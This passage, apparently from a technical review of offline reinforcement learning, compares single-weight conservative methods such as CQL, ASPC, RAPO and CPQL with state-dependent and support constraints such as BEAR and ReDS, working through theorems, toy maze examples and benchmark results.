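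Prioritised experience replay, a standard technique that could remedy too little training by drawing records with large errors more often, lowered CQL's score on the mildest version of the task. Jiang and colleagues think this is because resampling changes the mix of actions the learner sees, which in effect changes the behaviour policy. The fall in scores on AntMaze is thus weaker evidence against a single weight than the grid example, even though AntMaze is more realistic.

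### Differential concentrability

Singh and colleagues also propose a number for how uneven a dataset is from the point of view of a given policy, and they call it **differential concentrability**. Write m(s) for the share of all records that lie in state s. Then draw two states s₁ and s₂ independently from those the policy visits, and compute

> Cdiff = average of ( √( D(s₁)/m(s₁) ) − √( D(s₂)/m(s₂) ) )²

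where D(s) is the divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy in s. This is twice the variance of √(D/m) over the states that the policy visits. It is zero if the ratio D/m is the same everywhere, even if the policy is very far from the data everywhere.

Suppose the hallway and the room hold equal shares of the log and the policy visits them equally often. The desired policy copies the drivers in the hallway, where D = 0, and always takes the shortcut in the room, where D = 0.9²/0.09 = 9. The two square roots in Cdiff are then 0 and 4.24, so their squared difference is 18. Half of the random pairs contain the same state twice and contribute zero, so Cdiff = 9. CQL's policy at α = 0.05 is far from the data in both places and has Cdiff = 1.44. At α = 1 it is close to the data in both, and Cdiff = 0.0036.

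The best policy has the highest Cdiff because it departs from the data in one state and stays close to them in the other. A policy trained with a single α does this much less. Cdiff depends on the policy as well as the dataset, since it differs between policies even though the dataset is the same for all three.

Uneven coverage also raises Cdiff. If D = 1 in two states but the log has 400 times as much data for one as for the other, the two square roots differ by a factor of 20. Jiang and colleagues measure this unevenness directly with a variant of Cdiff that always draws one state from the well-covered part of the log and the other from the thinly covered part.

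The standard measure of data quality in offline reinforcement learning theory is the ordinary concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the log contains it. It measures the worst gap in the data, whereas Cdiff measures how much the gaps vary. A log that contains every action in every state can have a low ordinary coefficient and still have a high Cdiff.

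### A ceiling on improvement

With this measure, Singh and colleagues prove a theorem about every method that maximises return minus a single α times the divergence from the behaviour policy. A user of such a method chooses a safety level ζ, the largest loss relative to the behaviour policy that the user will accept. The theorem then caps how much the learned policy can gain over the behaviour policy, even if someone who knows the true maze picks the best α:

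> gain ≤ maximum over α of h(α)/(1 − γ)²
>
> subject to K · √(Cdiff/N)/(1 − γ)² − (α/(1 − γ)) · average D ≤ ζ

Here N is the total number of records, K collects constants and the confidence level, and h is a function that decreases as α grows. Both Cdiff and the average divergence belong to the policy that the method learns with weight α. (Two equations in the published appendix give the α term a plus sign. The minus sign follows from the CQL result on which the proof builds.)

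The constraint comes from the safe-improvement guarantee of Kumar and colleagues. In that guarantee, the possible loss includes a sampling error that grows with the average of √((D(s) + 1)/n(s)) over the visited states. Singh and colleagues replace this average with a smaller quantity based on Cdiff, so a policy that fails the new constraint would also fail the original one.

Next, they show that a policy that chooses nearly the same actions as the behaviour policy cannot earn a very different return. The gain is at most a constant times the average divergence between the two policies, divided by (1 − γ)².

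Raising α never increases the best policy's divergence. Let π₁ be the best policy for a weight α₁ and π₂ the best for a larger weight α₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own weight. Adding these two inequalities cancels the returns and shows that π₂ has no greater divergence than π₁. Because the divergence limits the gain, a larger α cannot raise the ceiling on the gain either.

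Singh and colleagues conclude that when Cdiff is large, single-weight methods need a large α to meet the safety level, which limits the gain. With a small α, these methods lose the safety guarantee.

The proof does not fully support this claim. To replace the sampling error, it applies an inequality for sums to averages and loses a factor. With S equally visited states, the square of the average of √(D/m) is at least Cdiff/(2(S − 1)), but the proof uses Cdiff itself. For 384 states, the number of cells in a 24 × 16 grid, restoring the factor makes the term with √Cdiff about 28 times smaller, so the constraint excludes far fewer policies.

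Singh and colleagues argue that a large Cdiff calls for a large α because α times the average divergence grows with α. In the two-state example, this product falls from 0.67 at α = 0.05 to 0.03 at α = 1. The lemma behind this step assumes a positive quantity, but the proof applies it to the negative of the divergence. A larger α still helps to meet the constraint in the example, because it moves the policy closer to the data, which shrinks Cdiff.

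The ceiling is also very high in practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The returns of two policies can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so, leaving constants aside, the ceiling is tighter than that limit only when the average divergence is below 0.02. If the data splits evenly between two actions, a policy that picks one of them 58 per cent of the time exceeds this threshold.

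The constraint limits what one can guarantee about a policy, but it does not measure how much performance the policy loses. A policy that violates it might still do much better than the behaviour policy, although the theorem does not guarantee this. A high Cdiff is therefore a reason for caution about single-weight methods, but it does not prove that they will fail on a particular dataset.

The largest gap is that Singh and colleagues prove no matching result for the remedy, a weight α(s) that varies by state. The theorem covers only methods with one α. No proof is needed that the best varying weight does at least as well as the best constant one, since a constant is a special case of α(s). In the two-state example it does much better, at 0.90 against 0.06. But whoever chose those weights knew that the hallway's estimate was wrong and the room's was right.

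A learner has to infer α(s) from the log and can get it wrong. If it puts 0.05 in the hallway and 1 in the room, the robot hits the wall six times in ten, seldom takes the shortcut, and loses 1.07 on average, which is worse than using either weight everywhere. The mistake is easy to make because both states have a rare action with a high estimated reward, and the estimate for hitting the wall is three times as high as the one for the shortcut. The clearest sign of which estimate to trust is the number of records behind it, which is one for the wall and a hundred for the shortcut.

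## The view that one well-chosen weight is enough

A learner that sets a separate weight in every state has to judge every state correctly from the log. In the two-state example, judging wrongly did worse than using either weight everywhere. Some researchers therefore keep a single weight and work on choosing it well, changing it during training, or improving the backups it protects. They support this approach with benchmark scores and, since 2026, a proof.

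### Early evidence for simple constraints

In 2019 the main alternative to a plain distance penalty was BEAR's approximate support constraint. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put BEAR and several simpler methods into one framework, BRAC, to change one component at a time. They tried several measures of the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, including the KL divergence and BEAR's own measure. After they tuned the weight for each measure, the scores were close, and BEAR's measure brought no clear gain over the KL divergence.

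The datasets limit what we can conclude from this. Each came from one partly trained policy, usually with random noise added by the same rule in every state. Such data don't mix states where the actions vary little with states where they vary a lot, so a constraint that treats the two differently would help little.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tested the simple approach on a wider range of data in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ReBRAC, is TD3+BC with a deeper Q-network, normalisation layers, larger batches and two constraint weights, one in the policy update and one in the backup. In a later comparison by Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ReBRAC averaged 81.2 to IQL's 72.9 on 18 datasets for the running robots, and 76.8 to IQL's 58.3 on AntMaze.

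ReBRAC uses the same two weights in every state but tunes them for each dataset by grid search. The search trains a policy for each candidate pair and runs it in the simulator, which a hospital or a factory could not do. According to Tan and colleagues, the performance of such methods collapses when one setting is used for all datasets. ReBRAC therefore supports the claim that a good single setting exists for each dataset, but it does not show how to find that setting offline.

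### Learning the weight during training

Tan and colleagues propose to learn the weight along with the policy. Their method, Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints (ASPC), starts from TD3+BC, whose policy outputs a single action π(s) and maximises

> mean over records of ( k · Q(s, π(s)) / average |Q| − (π(s) − a)² )

The first term favours high values and the second favours the recorded action a. The factor k works in the opposite direction to CQL's α, so a large k means a weak constraint. TD3+BC fixes k in advance, while ASPC adjusts it in a loop:

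1. Inner step: update the policy by one gradient step on this objective, with k at its current value.
2. Outer step: compute a second loss for the updated policy, and work out by the chain rule how a slightly different k in the inner step would have changed that loss.
3. Move k in the direction that lowers the second loss.

The outer loss has three terms. The first is the inner objective again, evaluated at the updated policy. The second is the square of the change in the average Q-value, which discourages sudden changes. The third multiplies that squared change by the largest squared distance between the policy's action and a recorded one, and by the largest change in that distance. Tan and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on how much one update improves the return, and this bound weakens as the policy moves away from the data. The outer step takes a lot of computation, so they run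 it only once for every ten policy updates.

The result is one number for the whole dataset. It changes with the dataset and the stage of training, but it is always the same in the hallway and the room. The third term takes a maximum over records, so the state where the policy strays farthest from the data limits k everywhere, much as the worst-covered state determines α in Theorem 3.2.

k started at 2.5, then settled near 0.1 on the robotic-hand tasks with narrow expert data and rose above 10 on the mazes. With one configuration for all datasets, ASPC averaged 82.1 on the running tasks and 74.5 on AntMaze, close to the scores of ReBRAC, which was tuned separately for each dataset. Fixing k from the start at ASPC's final value recovered about 70 per cent of the gain over TD3+BC, so much of that gain came from finding a suitable value of k.

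ASPC also has a CQL version, in which a learned weight replaces the hand-tuned coefficient. Unlike the Lagrangian version of CQL, it needs no budget τ, because it learns the weight from its effect on the policy. Over nine running datasets, ASPC raised CQL's average score from 75.7 to 81.6. The largest gains were on halfcheetah-medium (46.8 to 56.3), hopper-medium (61.3 to 71.6) and hopper-medium-expert (90.1 to 106.9), and the score fell slightly on one dataset. The comparison does not include the spread between training runs, and it leaves out AntMaze, where the Lagrangian version had helped CQL most in 2020.

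### Separate coefficients for acting and for backups

In TD3+BC, as in CQL, the policy chooses the robot's actions after training and supplies the next action a′ in each backup during training. Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these two uses call for different constraints, because a large change to the policy used in backups also changes the targets that the Q-network learns from. Their method, RAPO, trains two policies on the same Q-networks and learns a coefficient for each with the same kind of inner and outer step as ASPC. As with k, a larger coefficient means a weaker constraint.

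For the acting policy, the outer step estimates how much the trial update improves the action. Suppose the Q-value of a one-dimensional action a is 2a − a², and the update moves the policy from a = 0 to a = 0.5. The slope of Q is 2 at the start, so a linear estimate of the gain is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The slope falls to 1 by the end, and RAPO subtracts half of this drop times the distance moved, ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The resulting score of 0.75 equals the true gain. For Q-functions that are not quadratic, the score is only an approximation.

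For the policy that supplies backup actions, RAPO takes the root mean square of the changes that the trial update makes to the backup targets. ASPC squares the change in the average value, so a rise of 1 in one state and a fall of 1 in another cancel out, whereas RAPO's measure would be 1.

RAPO therefore takes account of changes in individual states, but neither coefficient depends on the state, since each comes from one trainable number. Across 15 datasets, the acting coefficient ended between 7.1 and 23.3 and the backup coefficient between 6.0 and 18.2. On any one dataset, the acting coefficient was at most about one and a half times the backup coefficient, so the coefficients varied more across datasets than they differed from each other.

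The TD3+BC version of RAPO averaged 83.0 over the 15 datasets, against 77.6 for ASPC and 61.2 for TD3+BC. Its lead over ASPC is uncertain, because Cho and colleagues used the final scores to choose the coefficients' learning rate separately for each dataset. With a rate of 0.0003 for every dataset, the average is 78.1. ASPC also scored only 63.7 on AntMaze in their run, about 11 points below the score Tan and colleagues report. The improvement over TD3+BC is much larger than either discrepancy. RAPO also has an IQL version, which raised IQL's average from 69.3 to 73.5. This version needs only the acting coefficient, because IQL's backups do not use the policy. Cho and colleagues did not test a CQL version.

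### Longer backups with one penalty weight

ASPC and RAPO adjust the constraint and leave the form of the backup alone. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse. Their method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) or CPQL, keeps the CQL loss with one α but looks several steps ahead along each recorded run. For step i of a run, the target is

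> targetᵢ = rᵢ + γ · [ (1 − λ) · Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λ · targetᵢ₊₁ ]

The parameter λ (0 ≤ λ < 1) sets how much the target depends on what happened next in the recorded run. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary backup. Kim and Oh follow each run for at most five steps.

In the corridor from the first section, the ordinary backup passed the overestimate of 1.3 in cell 3 on to cell 4, which got 1.17 instead of 0.729. If λ = 0.5, the recorded driver goes straight to the exit, and the values nearer the exit are correct, then the recorded part of the target is 0.81 and cell 4 gets 0.9 × (0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.95. This halves the error without changing α.

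The drawback is that the target also includes the drivers' mistakes. With a fixed log, the Q-values converge to those of a mixed policy, which follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. CQL's correction averages to zero over the behaviour policy's actions, so each backup lowers the mixed policy's value by α(1 − λ) · DCQL(s) instead of α · DCQL(s). The penalty shrinks by the same factor in every state, so λ does not make it stricter in the hallway relative to the room.

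Kim and Oh prove that, with a large enough α, CPQL does not overestimate the mixed policy's value and the mixed policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The mixed policy's shortfall from the best policy has two parts. One grows with λ and with the behaviour policy's distance from the best policy, and the other grows with α(1 − λ). A larger λ therefore suits better data. The theorems apply to the mixed policy, but the algorithm trains only the learned policy.

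The table gives average normalised scores per dataset. EPQ varies the penalty by state, and Kim and Oh ran it themselves.

| Tasks | Datasets | CQL | EPQ | CPQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running robots | 15 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| Robotic hand | 8 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 66.3 |

CPQL outscored CQL on most datasets, but on antmaze-umaze-diverse it scored 68.6 to CQL's 84.0. On walker2d, CPQL's score also depended less on α than CQL's did, and it stayed high at small values. This is some of the best evidence for the single-weight view, because a small α leaves the policy free to improve while the longer backups limit some of the errors that a larger penalty would otherwise have to limit. The comparison with EPQ is less decisive. CPQL changes the backup and EPQ changes the penalty, but no method in this comparison does both, so the scores do not show whether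 a varying penalty would still help with longer backups.

### A guarantee for one global weight

Kumar and colleagues proved their results on CQL mainly for values stored in a table. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove a bound on how far CQL's policy falls short of the best one when the Q-function comes from a general class of functions, such as a neural network. They put the adjustable weight on the Bellman error. With the weight on the penalty instead, their version of CQL minimises

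> α · mean over records of ( V(s) − Q(s, a) ) + ½ · mean over records of ( Q(s, a) − backup )²
>
> where V(s) = κ · log Σₐ πref(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/κ )

Here πref is a reference policy that the user supplies, and κ is a positive number. If πref gives all actions equal probability and κ = 1, V(s) is the log-sum-exp of CQL(H) minus a constant. The algorithm solves this as one problem instead of repeating small updates, and it uses a second function fitted to the data for the backup.

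The proof needs several assumptions:

- The class of Q-functions contains the true optimal one.
- The class used for backups contains the backup of every candidate Q-function, a condition called Bellman completeness.
- The log covers what the best policy does. The coverage number C* is the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of the best policy's share of visits to the log's share of records. It must be finite, but the log need not cover other policies ("partial coverage").
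- The records fit together as complete runs do, so that the states recorded at one step are distributed as the actions recorded at the step before would lead to. A mixture of several drivers' full runs satisfies this, but a log from which someone has deleted records cell by cell may not.
- The return includes a charge of κ times the KL divergence between the policy and πref at every step.

The fourth assumption explains why the penalty produces cautious estimates. When the Bellman error is small, the recorded rewards link the values of successive states. Adding up these links over a run gives a predicted value for the starting state equal to the recorded return plus the total of V(s) − Q(s, a), so minimising that total lowers the predicted value.

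Liu and colleagues prove by example that the first three assumptions are not enough without the last. A robot chooses between two doors, one of whose average reward is higher by a small amount Δ. That door leads to room B, where the recorded action earns 1. The other leads to room A, where the recorded action earns 0 and two unrecorded actions earn 1 and −2, but the log does not show which is which. Many intermediate cells hide which door leads to which room. A fully informed robot could earn 1 in either room, so it would find the doors almost equally good. A robot that relies on the log can safely earn 1 only in room B, so it loses about 1 by choosing the wrong door, however small Δ is. Telling the doors apart by their rewards takes about 1/Δ² records. With the KL penalty, a small error in Q changes the best policy only slightly, which makes the problem learnable.

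Write H for the number of steps in a run, n for the total number of records, and L for the logarithm of the sizes of the two function classes divided by the allowed probability of failure. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

> (H⁴/κ²) · ( H²L/(αn) + H·C*·α )

The first term comes from sampling error, which a weak penalty fails to outweigh. The second comes from the penalty itself, which pulls the Q-values away from their backups. Liu and colleagues leave the weight free. The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, when

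> α = √( H·L/(C*·n) ), which makes the sum 2 · √( H³·L·C*/n )

One global weight gives an error that shrinks as 1/√n. For example, let H²L = 20 and H·C* = 2. With 1,000 records the best α is 0.1 and the sum of the two error terms is 0.4, while with 100,000 records the best α is 0.01 and the sum is 0.04. Keeping α at 0.1 would have left the sum at about 0.2, because the second term does not shrink with more data.

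The weight is therefore the same in every state but must fall as the dataset grows. Kumar and colleagues' Atari weights roughly fit this pattern. With ten times as much data, they lowered α from 4.0 to 1.0, while the formula would give 1.3. Nobody knows C* in advance, but setting α to any constant divided by √n preserves the rate, although the bound then grows in proportion to C* instead of its square root.

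### How this fits with the ceiling on improvement

Singh and colleagues' theorem on the limits of single-weight methods is consistent with this guarantee when data are plentiful. Its sampling-error term also shrinks as 1/√N, so a larger log permits a smaller α and raises the limit on what a single weight can achieve. The disagreement is about logs in which some important states have little data, where the 1/√n rate is a weaker guarantee than it seems.

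Suppose the best route goes through a hallway, and 50 of the 100 runs in the log take it, so C* is 2. Now add 9,900 runs that go through the room instead. The log is a hundred times larger, but the hallway's share falls to 0.5 per cent and C* rises to 200. The bound depends on C*/n, which is unchanged, so the guaranteed error stays the same. It shrinks as 1/√n only if new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones. In effect, the guaranteed error depends on the number of records in the worst-covered part of the best route. This coverage requirement is weaker than the condition in Theorem 3.2, which counts every state in the log, because a thinly covered side passage does no harm if the best policy never enters it.

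The two theorems also use different benchmarks for the learned policy. Singh and colleagues measure how much it improves on the drivers. Liu and colleagues compare it with the policy that has the highest return after subtracting a KL penalty, whose weight κ is the same in the hallway and the room. If πref is the behaviour policy, their best policy is itself subject to a distribution constraint that is uniform across states, so CQL can match it and still take the shortcut less often than it should.

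Lowering κ brings the comparison closer to the ordinary return, but the factor 1/κ² then increases the bound. The penalty subtracts an amount proportional to κ from the truly best policy's return, while the bound is proportional to 1/(κ²√n). Balancing the two requires κ to shrink as n^(−1/6), and the guaranteed error in ordinary return shrinks at the same rate, provided C* stays bounded. Halving that error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times for the return with the penalty included.

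## Constraining the policy to the data's support

In the two-state example, the robot should always take the shortcut through the room, although only one driver in ten did. A support constraint would allow this because the shortcut is a recorded action. It could also keep the robot away from untested actions in every state, without anyone having to choose a weight for each one. However, such a constraint is difficult to build from samples.

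### BEAR

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, made an early attempt. Their method, BEAR, trains the policy to seek high Q-values but caps its maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the recorded actions. The MMD starts from a measure of similarity between two actions, such as k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|/σ), which is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

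> average k between two policy actions
> − 2 · average k between a policy action and a recorded action
> + average k between two recorded actions

The formula uses only samples, so BEAR does not require the probabilities in πβ. The exact MMD is zero only when the two distributions match, so it compares whole distributions, not just their supports. But BEAR estimates it from a few samples per state, and this estimate is not very sensitive to exact probabilities.

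Suppose half the drivers approaching a pillar steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). With σ = 10, a policy that always steers right has a squared MMD of 0.091, and one that makes an extreme turn of +3 has 0.42. A cap of 0.1 allows the first and forbids the second, as a support constraint should. But it also allows a policy that drives straight into the pillar (0), which no driver did, because that policy has a squared MMD of 0.0997. With σ = 1, the values are much further apart, at 0.43 for always steering right and 0.83 for hitting the pillar, but a cap of 0.1 would then forbid both.

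### Reweighting the behaviour policy

Singh and colleagues took a different approach with ReDS (short for "reweighting distribution constraints to support"), which modifies CQL. They observed that a distribution constraint becomes a support constraint if it compares the policy with a suitably reweighted version of the data. The reweighting multiplies the probability of each recorded action in a state by some factor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learned policy uses only recorded actions, some choice of factors reproduces it exactly, so its distance from the reweighted data is zero. In the room, factors of 10 for the shortcut and 0 for the other action turn the drivers' probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 into 1 and 0. If the policy uses an action that nobody took, no choice of factors can reproduce it, because that action's probability stays zero whatever the factor.

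The obvious way to apply this to CQL is to raise the values of the reweighted actions instead of the recorded ones. Singh and colleagues decided against it. The learner would need a fitted model of the behaviour policy, and an error in that model could raise the value of an action that the data do not contain. They left the push-up term alone and changed the push-down term, which in ReDS uses the mixture

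> μ(a|s) = ½ · π(a|s) + ½ · ρ(a|s)

Half of the push-down term's weight is on the learned policy's actions, so the penalty still lowers the values of untested actions. The other half is on the actions of a second policy, ρ, which favours poor actions that the drivers often took. CQL's push-up term raises the value of every common action, good or bad, and ρ offsets part of that rise for the bad ones. The equal split is arbitrary, and Singh and colleagues write that any non-zero weight on ρ would work. They kept the mixture in the version published at NeurIPS in 2023.

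### Training the second policy

The target for ρ is

> ρ(a|s) proportional to πβ(a|s) · exp( −A(s, a)/T )

where A(s, a) is the advantage and T is a temperature. An action with an advantage of −1 gets its recorded probability multiplied by e^(1/T) before rescaling, and one with an advantage of +1 gets it divided by the same number. Unrecorded actions keep a probability of zero.

The learner can reach this target without modelling πβ separately, by a weighted form of imitation:

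> maximise over ρ: mean over records of ( exp( −A(s, a)/T ) · log ρ(a|s) )

Without the exponential weight, this objective is ordinary behavioural cloning. AWR, the imitation method that failed in the maze, uses the same objective with a plus sign in the exponent, so it copies the better recorded actions instead of the worse ones that ρ copies. Singh and colleagues limit the exponent to between −10 and 5, so no record gets a weight above e⁵, about 148.

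When T is very low, ρ concentrates on the worst recorded action in each state, and when T is very high, all the weights are close to 1 and ρ nearly matches the drivers' distribution of actions.

The Q-network then minimises

> α · mean over states of ( ½ Eπ[Q(s, a)] + ½ Eρ[Q(s, a)] − Eπβ[Q(s, a)] )
> + ½ · mean over records of ( Q(s, a) − BQₖ(s, a) )²

The method still uses one α for all states. It adds one step to CQL's training loop. Before each update of the Q-network, the learner estimates the advantage of each recorded action in the batch as its Q-value minus the Q-value of an action drawn from the current policy, then takes one gradient step on ρ.

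The method adds a third network, which needs its own gradient step, and evaluates the Q-network more times. In the published code listing, the penalty uses 12 sampled actions per state, where the same code without ρ would use 8. Singh and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but do not measure it. Users also have to tune T, which worked best at 0.3 on AntMaze, 1 on the robot-arm tasks and 5 on Atari.

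The listing does not quite match the method. It averages the advantage over the whole batch before taking the exponential, so every record in the batch gets the same weight and ρ simply imitates the drivers. It also evaluates the next action in the current state instead of the next state, which would break any Q-learning program. The listing is probably a careless transcription of the program that produced the results.

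### How one update changes

CQL's one-step result holds for any push-down distribution μ, so the ReDS version (Lemma 4.1) follows by substituting the mixture:

> Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = BQₖ(s, a) − α · ( (π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2πβ(a|s)) − 1 )

Let g(a|s) = ρ(a|s)/πβ(a|s), which is exp(−A/T) divided by its average over the recorded actions. The correction then splits into two parts:

> Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = BQₖ(s, a) − (α/2) · ( π(a|s)/πβ(a|s) − 1 ) − (α/2) · ( g(a|s) − 1 )

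The first part is CQL's own correction with half the weight. The second part is the whole effect of choosing poor actions for ρ. It raises the value of actions with g below 1, which are the better of the recorded actions, and lowers the value of the worse ones.

In the room, πβ is 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the other action. Suppose the learned policy now takes the shortcut with probability 0.9, and the shortcut's advantage is 1 while the other action's is 0. Only the difference between the advantages affects ρ. With T = 1, the weights are 0.1 · e⁻¹ = 0.037 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the other action, so ρ is 0.039 and 0.961, respectively.

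| Update | Shortcut | Other action | Gap the penalty opens against the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL with α | −8α | +0.89α | 8.89α |
| CQL with α/2 | −4α | +0.44α | 4.44α |
| ReDS with α | −3.70α | +0.41α | 4.11α |

ReDS cuts the gap by 4.78α. Halving the weight on π accounts for 4.44α of this, and a CQL user could get the same reduction by halving α. The choice of actions for ρ accounts for the other 0.34α, or 7 per cent of the cut. The halving applies in every state, including the hallway, where a weaker penalty is not wanted. Only the 0.34α can add variation between states beyond what CQL's penalty already has.

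Lowering the temperature does not add much. As T approaches 0, ρ always takes the common action, and the gap in the room shrinks only to 3.89α. This is because g for any action cannot exceed 1/πβ, which is 1.11 for an action the drivers took nine times in ten. ρ has a larger effect when the poor action is rare than it does in the maze's rooms, where most drivers took the poor action. If nine drivers in ten had taken the shortcut and the learned policy did the same, CQL would leave both values alone, while ReDS with T = 1 would lower the other action's value relative to the shortcut's by 0.73α.

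### The implied objective

Averaging the correction over the policy's own actions gives the penalty on a state. Since the average of π/πβ − 1 is DCQL(s), the result is

> (α/2) · ( DCQL(s) + Σₐ π(a|s) · g(a|s) − 1 )

and ReDS maximises the return in the recorded maze minus the discounted sum of these penalties. This is Lemma 4.2, apart from the −1, a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Singh and colleagues interpret the sum over π · g as a term that lets the policy concentrate on good actions wherever the drivers' behaviour was varied. Where all the drivers did the same thing, g is 1 for that action and the term has no effect.

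But the sum of π · g is never negative, so the term can reduce the penalty on a state by at most α/2, no matter how large DCQL(s) is. The next table gives the penalty on a policy that always takes one good action, for different probabilities of that action in the data. The last column shows the most favourable case for ReDS, where ρ always takes some worse action.

| Probability in the data | CQL with α | CQL with α/2 | ReDS with α, T near 0 |
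| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1α | 0.5α | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3α | 1.5α | 1α |
| 0.05 | 19α | 9.5α | 9α |

When two actions are equally common, ReDS behaves like a true support constraint and lets the policy choose freely between them. In an open hall with four equally common directions, it removes two-thirds of CQL's penalty. But for a good shortcut that one driver in twenty took, ρ hardly matters, and the penalty is still 9α. A strict support constraint would not penalise the policy in any of these three cases. *Policy Constraint By Only Support Constraint For Offline Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to this by maximising the total probability that the learned policy gives to actions inside the support. If the shortcut counts as supported, a policy that always takes it and a policy that copies the drivers both score 1 on that measure.

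ReDS varies the penalty's strength between states substantially more than CQL does only when advantages are large compared with T. When they are small, g is approximately 1 − (A − average A)/T, which is linear in the advantage. If the discount factor is also zero, as in the two-state example, the extra term multiplies every advantage by 1 + α/(2T). ReDS is then equivalent to CQL with a weight of αT/(2T + α) in every state, which is less than half of α.

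The adjustment also depends on the learned advantages being right. In the hallway, the faulty sensor record made hitting the wall look better by 3. With T = 1, ρ hits the wall 0.1 per cent of the time, against the drivers' 2 per cent. The second part of the correction therefore raises the value of hitting the wall by 0.47α, but raises the value of the shortcut, which really is better, by only 0.30α. ReDS cannot account for the first estimate being based on one record and the second on a hundred.

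### The maze

ReDS succeeded in 80 per cent of runs in the maze of hallways and rooms. Halving the weight is unlikely to explain this, because CQL failed there at every α that Singh and colleagues tried.

The one-step formula does not explain it well either. In the rooms, the drivers chose the misleading direction 80 per cent of the time and the right one perhaps 5 per cent. For a policy that always goes the right way, CQL's penalty creates a gap of 20α between them. Halving the weight reduces the gap to 10α, and ρ can reduce it only to 9.4α.

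Training may amplify the effect, because lowering a poor action's value lowers its advantage and raises its share of ρ, so its value falls again in the next round. The formula also assumes a table of values, whereas Singh and colleagues used a network with deliberately confusing inputs. They did not report a maze experiment with ρ replaced by a plain imitation of the drivers, which would have shown how much the choice of poor actions mattered.

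### AntMaze with uneven noise

For a harder test, Singh and colleagues recorded new data in the medium and large AntMaze layouts, using the controller that had produced the standard datasets but disturbing its actions by amounts that depend on the robot's position. In the "noisy" datasets, the disturbance is mostly random noise whose variance changes along the maze. The "biased" datasets also include a strong push in one direction, which changes along the maze. Singh and colleagues measure unevenness by how much the policy's divergence from the data varies across states, and by this measure the noisy datasets are more uneven than the biased ones.

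The table shows average scores. EDAC trains many Q-networks and relies on their lowest estimates. The preprint classifies it, like BEAR, as a support constraint.

| Dataset | BEAR | EDAC | IQL | CQL | ReDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| medium-noisy | 0 | 0 | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| medium-biased | 0 | 0 | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| large-noisy | 0 | 0 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| large-biased | 0 | 0 | 41 | 50 | 45 |

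ReDS scored 18 and 11 points higher than CQL on the two noisy datasets, matched it on medium-biased and scored 5 points lower on large-biased. Each score averages only three training runs, so the two results on biased data are too close to separate the methods, but the 18-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. For every method, Singh and colleagues ran saved versions of the policy in the simulator and kept the best one, which a real offline user could not do.

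ReDS's lead may still come partly from the penalty weight α. Both methods used the Lagrangian version of CQL, which adjusts α until the gap between the push-down and push-up terms meets a budget, and both had a budget of 1. That budget is looser for ReDS because half of its gap compares ρ with the drivers. This half is negative when ρ picks poor actions, so the half for the learned policy can grow. Ignoring the difference between a plain average and the log-sum-exp, the learned policy's values can then exceed the drivers' by at least 2 under ReDS, but by only 1 under CQL. A fair comparison would have given CQL a budget of 2 or more. ReDS also had a temperature chosen from four values, while CQL kept the budget from the standard mazes.

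BEAR and EDAC failed completely, even though Singh and colleagues tried several settings of each, including two similarity measures for BEAR and between 10 and 100 Q-networks for EDAC. BEAR had already scored close to zero on the standard medium and large mazes in 2020, so its zeros here do not show that uneven data caused the failure.

On six standard datasets for the running robots, ReDS averaged 91.7 and CQL 87.3, and ReDS scored higher on five of the six. Singh and colleagues did not expect an improvement, because the variety of actions in these datasets differs little between states. One would expect a generally weaker penalty to produce a small gain on such data.

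### Robot arms and Atari games

The next tasks use camera images. A WidowX robot arm has to pick up an object and place it in a container, earning a reward of 1 only for success. Singh and colleagues collected the data with scripted controllers that grasped the object fairly reliably but, with a bias of 85 per cent, carried it to the wrong place. A learner therefore has to copy how the controllers grasp the object but change where they put it. In the bin-sorting tasks, the arm has to put two objects into their correct bins. The scores are success rates in per cent.

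| Task | CQL | ReDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 15.1 ± 0.4 |
| Bin sorting, easy | 31.2 ± 0.3 | 31.4 ± 0.3 |
| Bin sorting, hard | 6.1 ± 0.2 | 23.1 ± 0.7 |

The controllers themselves succeeded in 4 per cent of pick-and-place runs, so CQL had barely improved on them. ReDS made no difference on the easy sorting data, the least uneven of the three, and nearly quadrupled the success rate on the hard data, the most uneven. This is what we would expect from the argument for support constraints. Singh and colleagues don't report how many training runs the ± figures are based on, and they again ran the saved policies to choose the best one. They took CQL's settings from an earlier robot study without retuning them, so a smaller α might have closed part of the gap here too.

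For Atari, Singh and colleagues used episodes recorded during the training of an online Q-learning agent. They kept the early parts of episodes from late in training, when the agent played well and with little randomness, and the late parts of episodes from early in training, when it played badly and erratically. They built two datasets for each of ten games, one combining data from two stages of training and the other from five. ReDS had higher mean and interquartile mean scores than CQL on both kinds of dataset.

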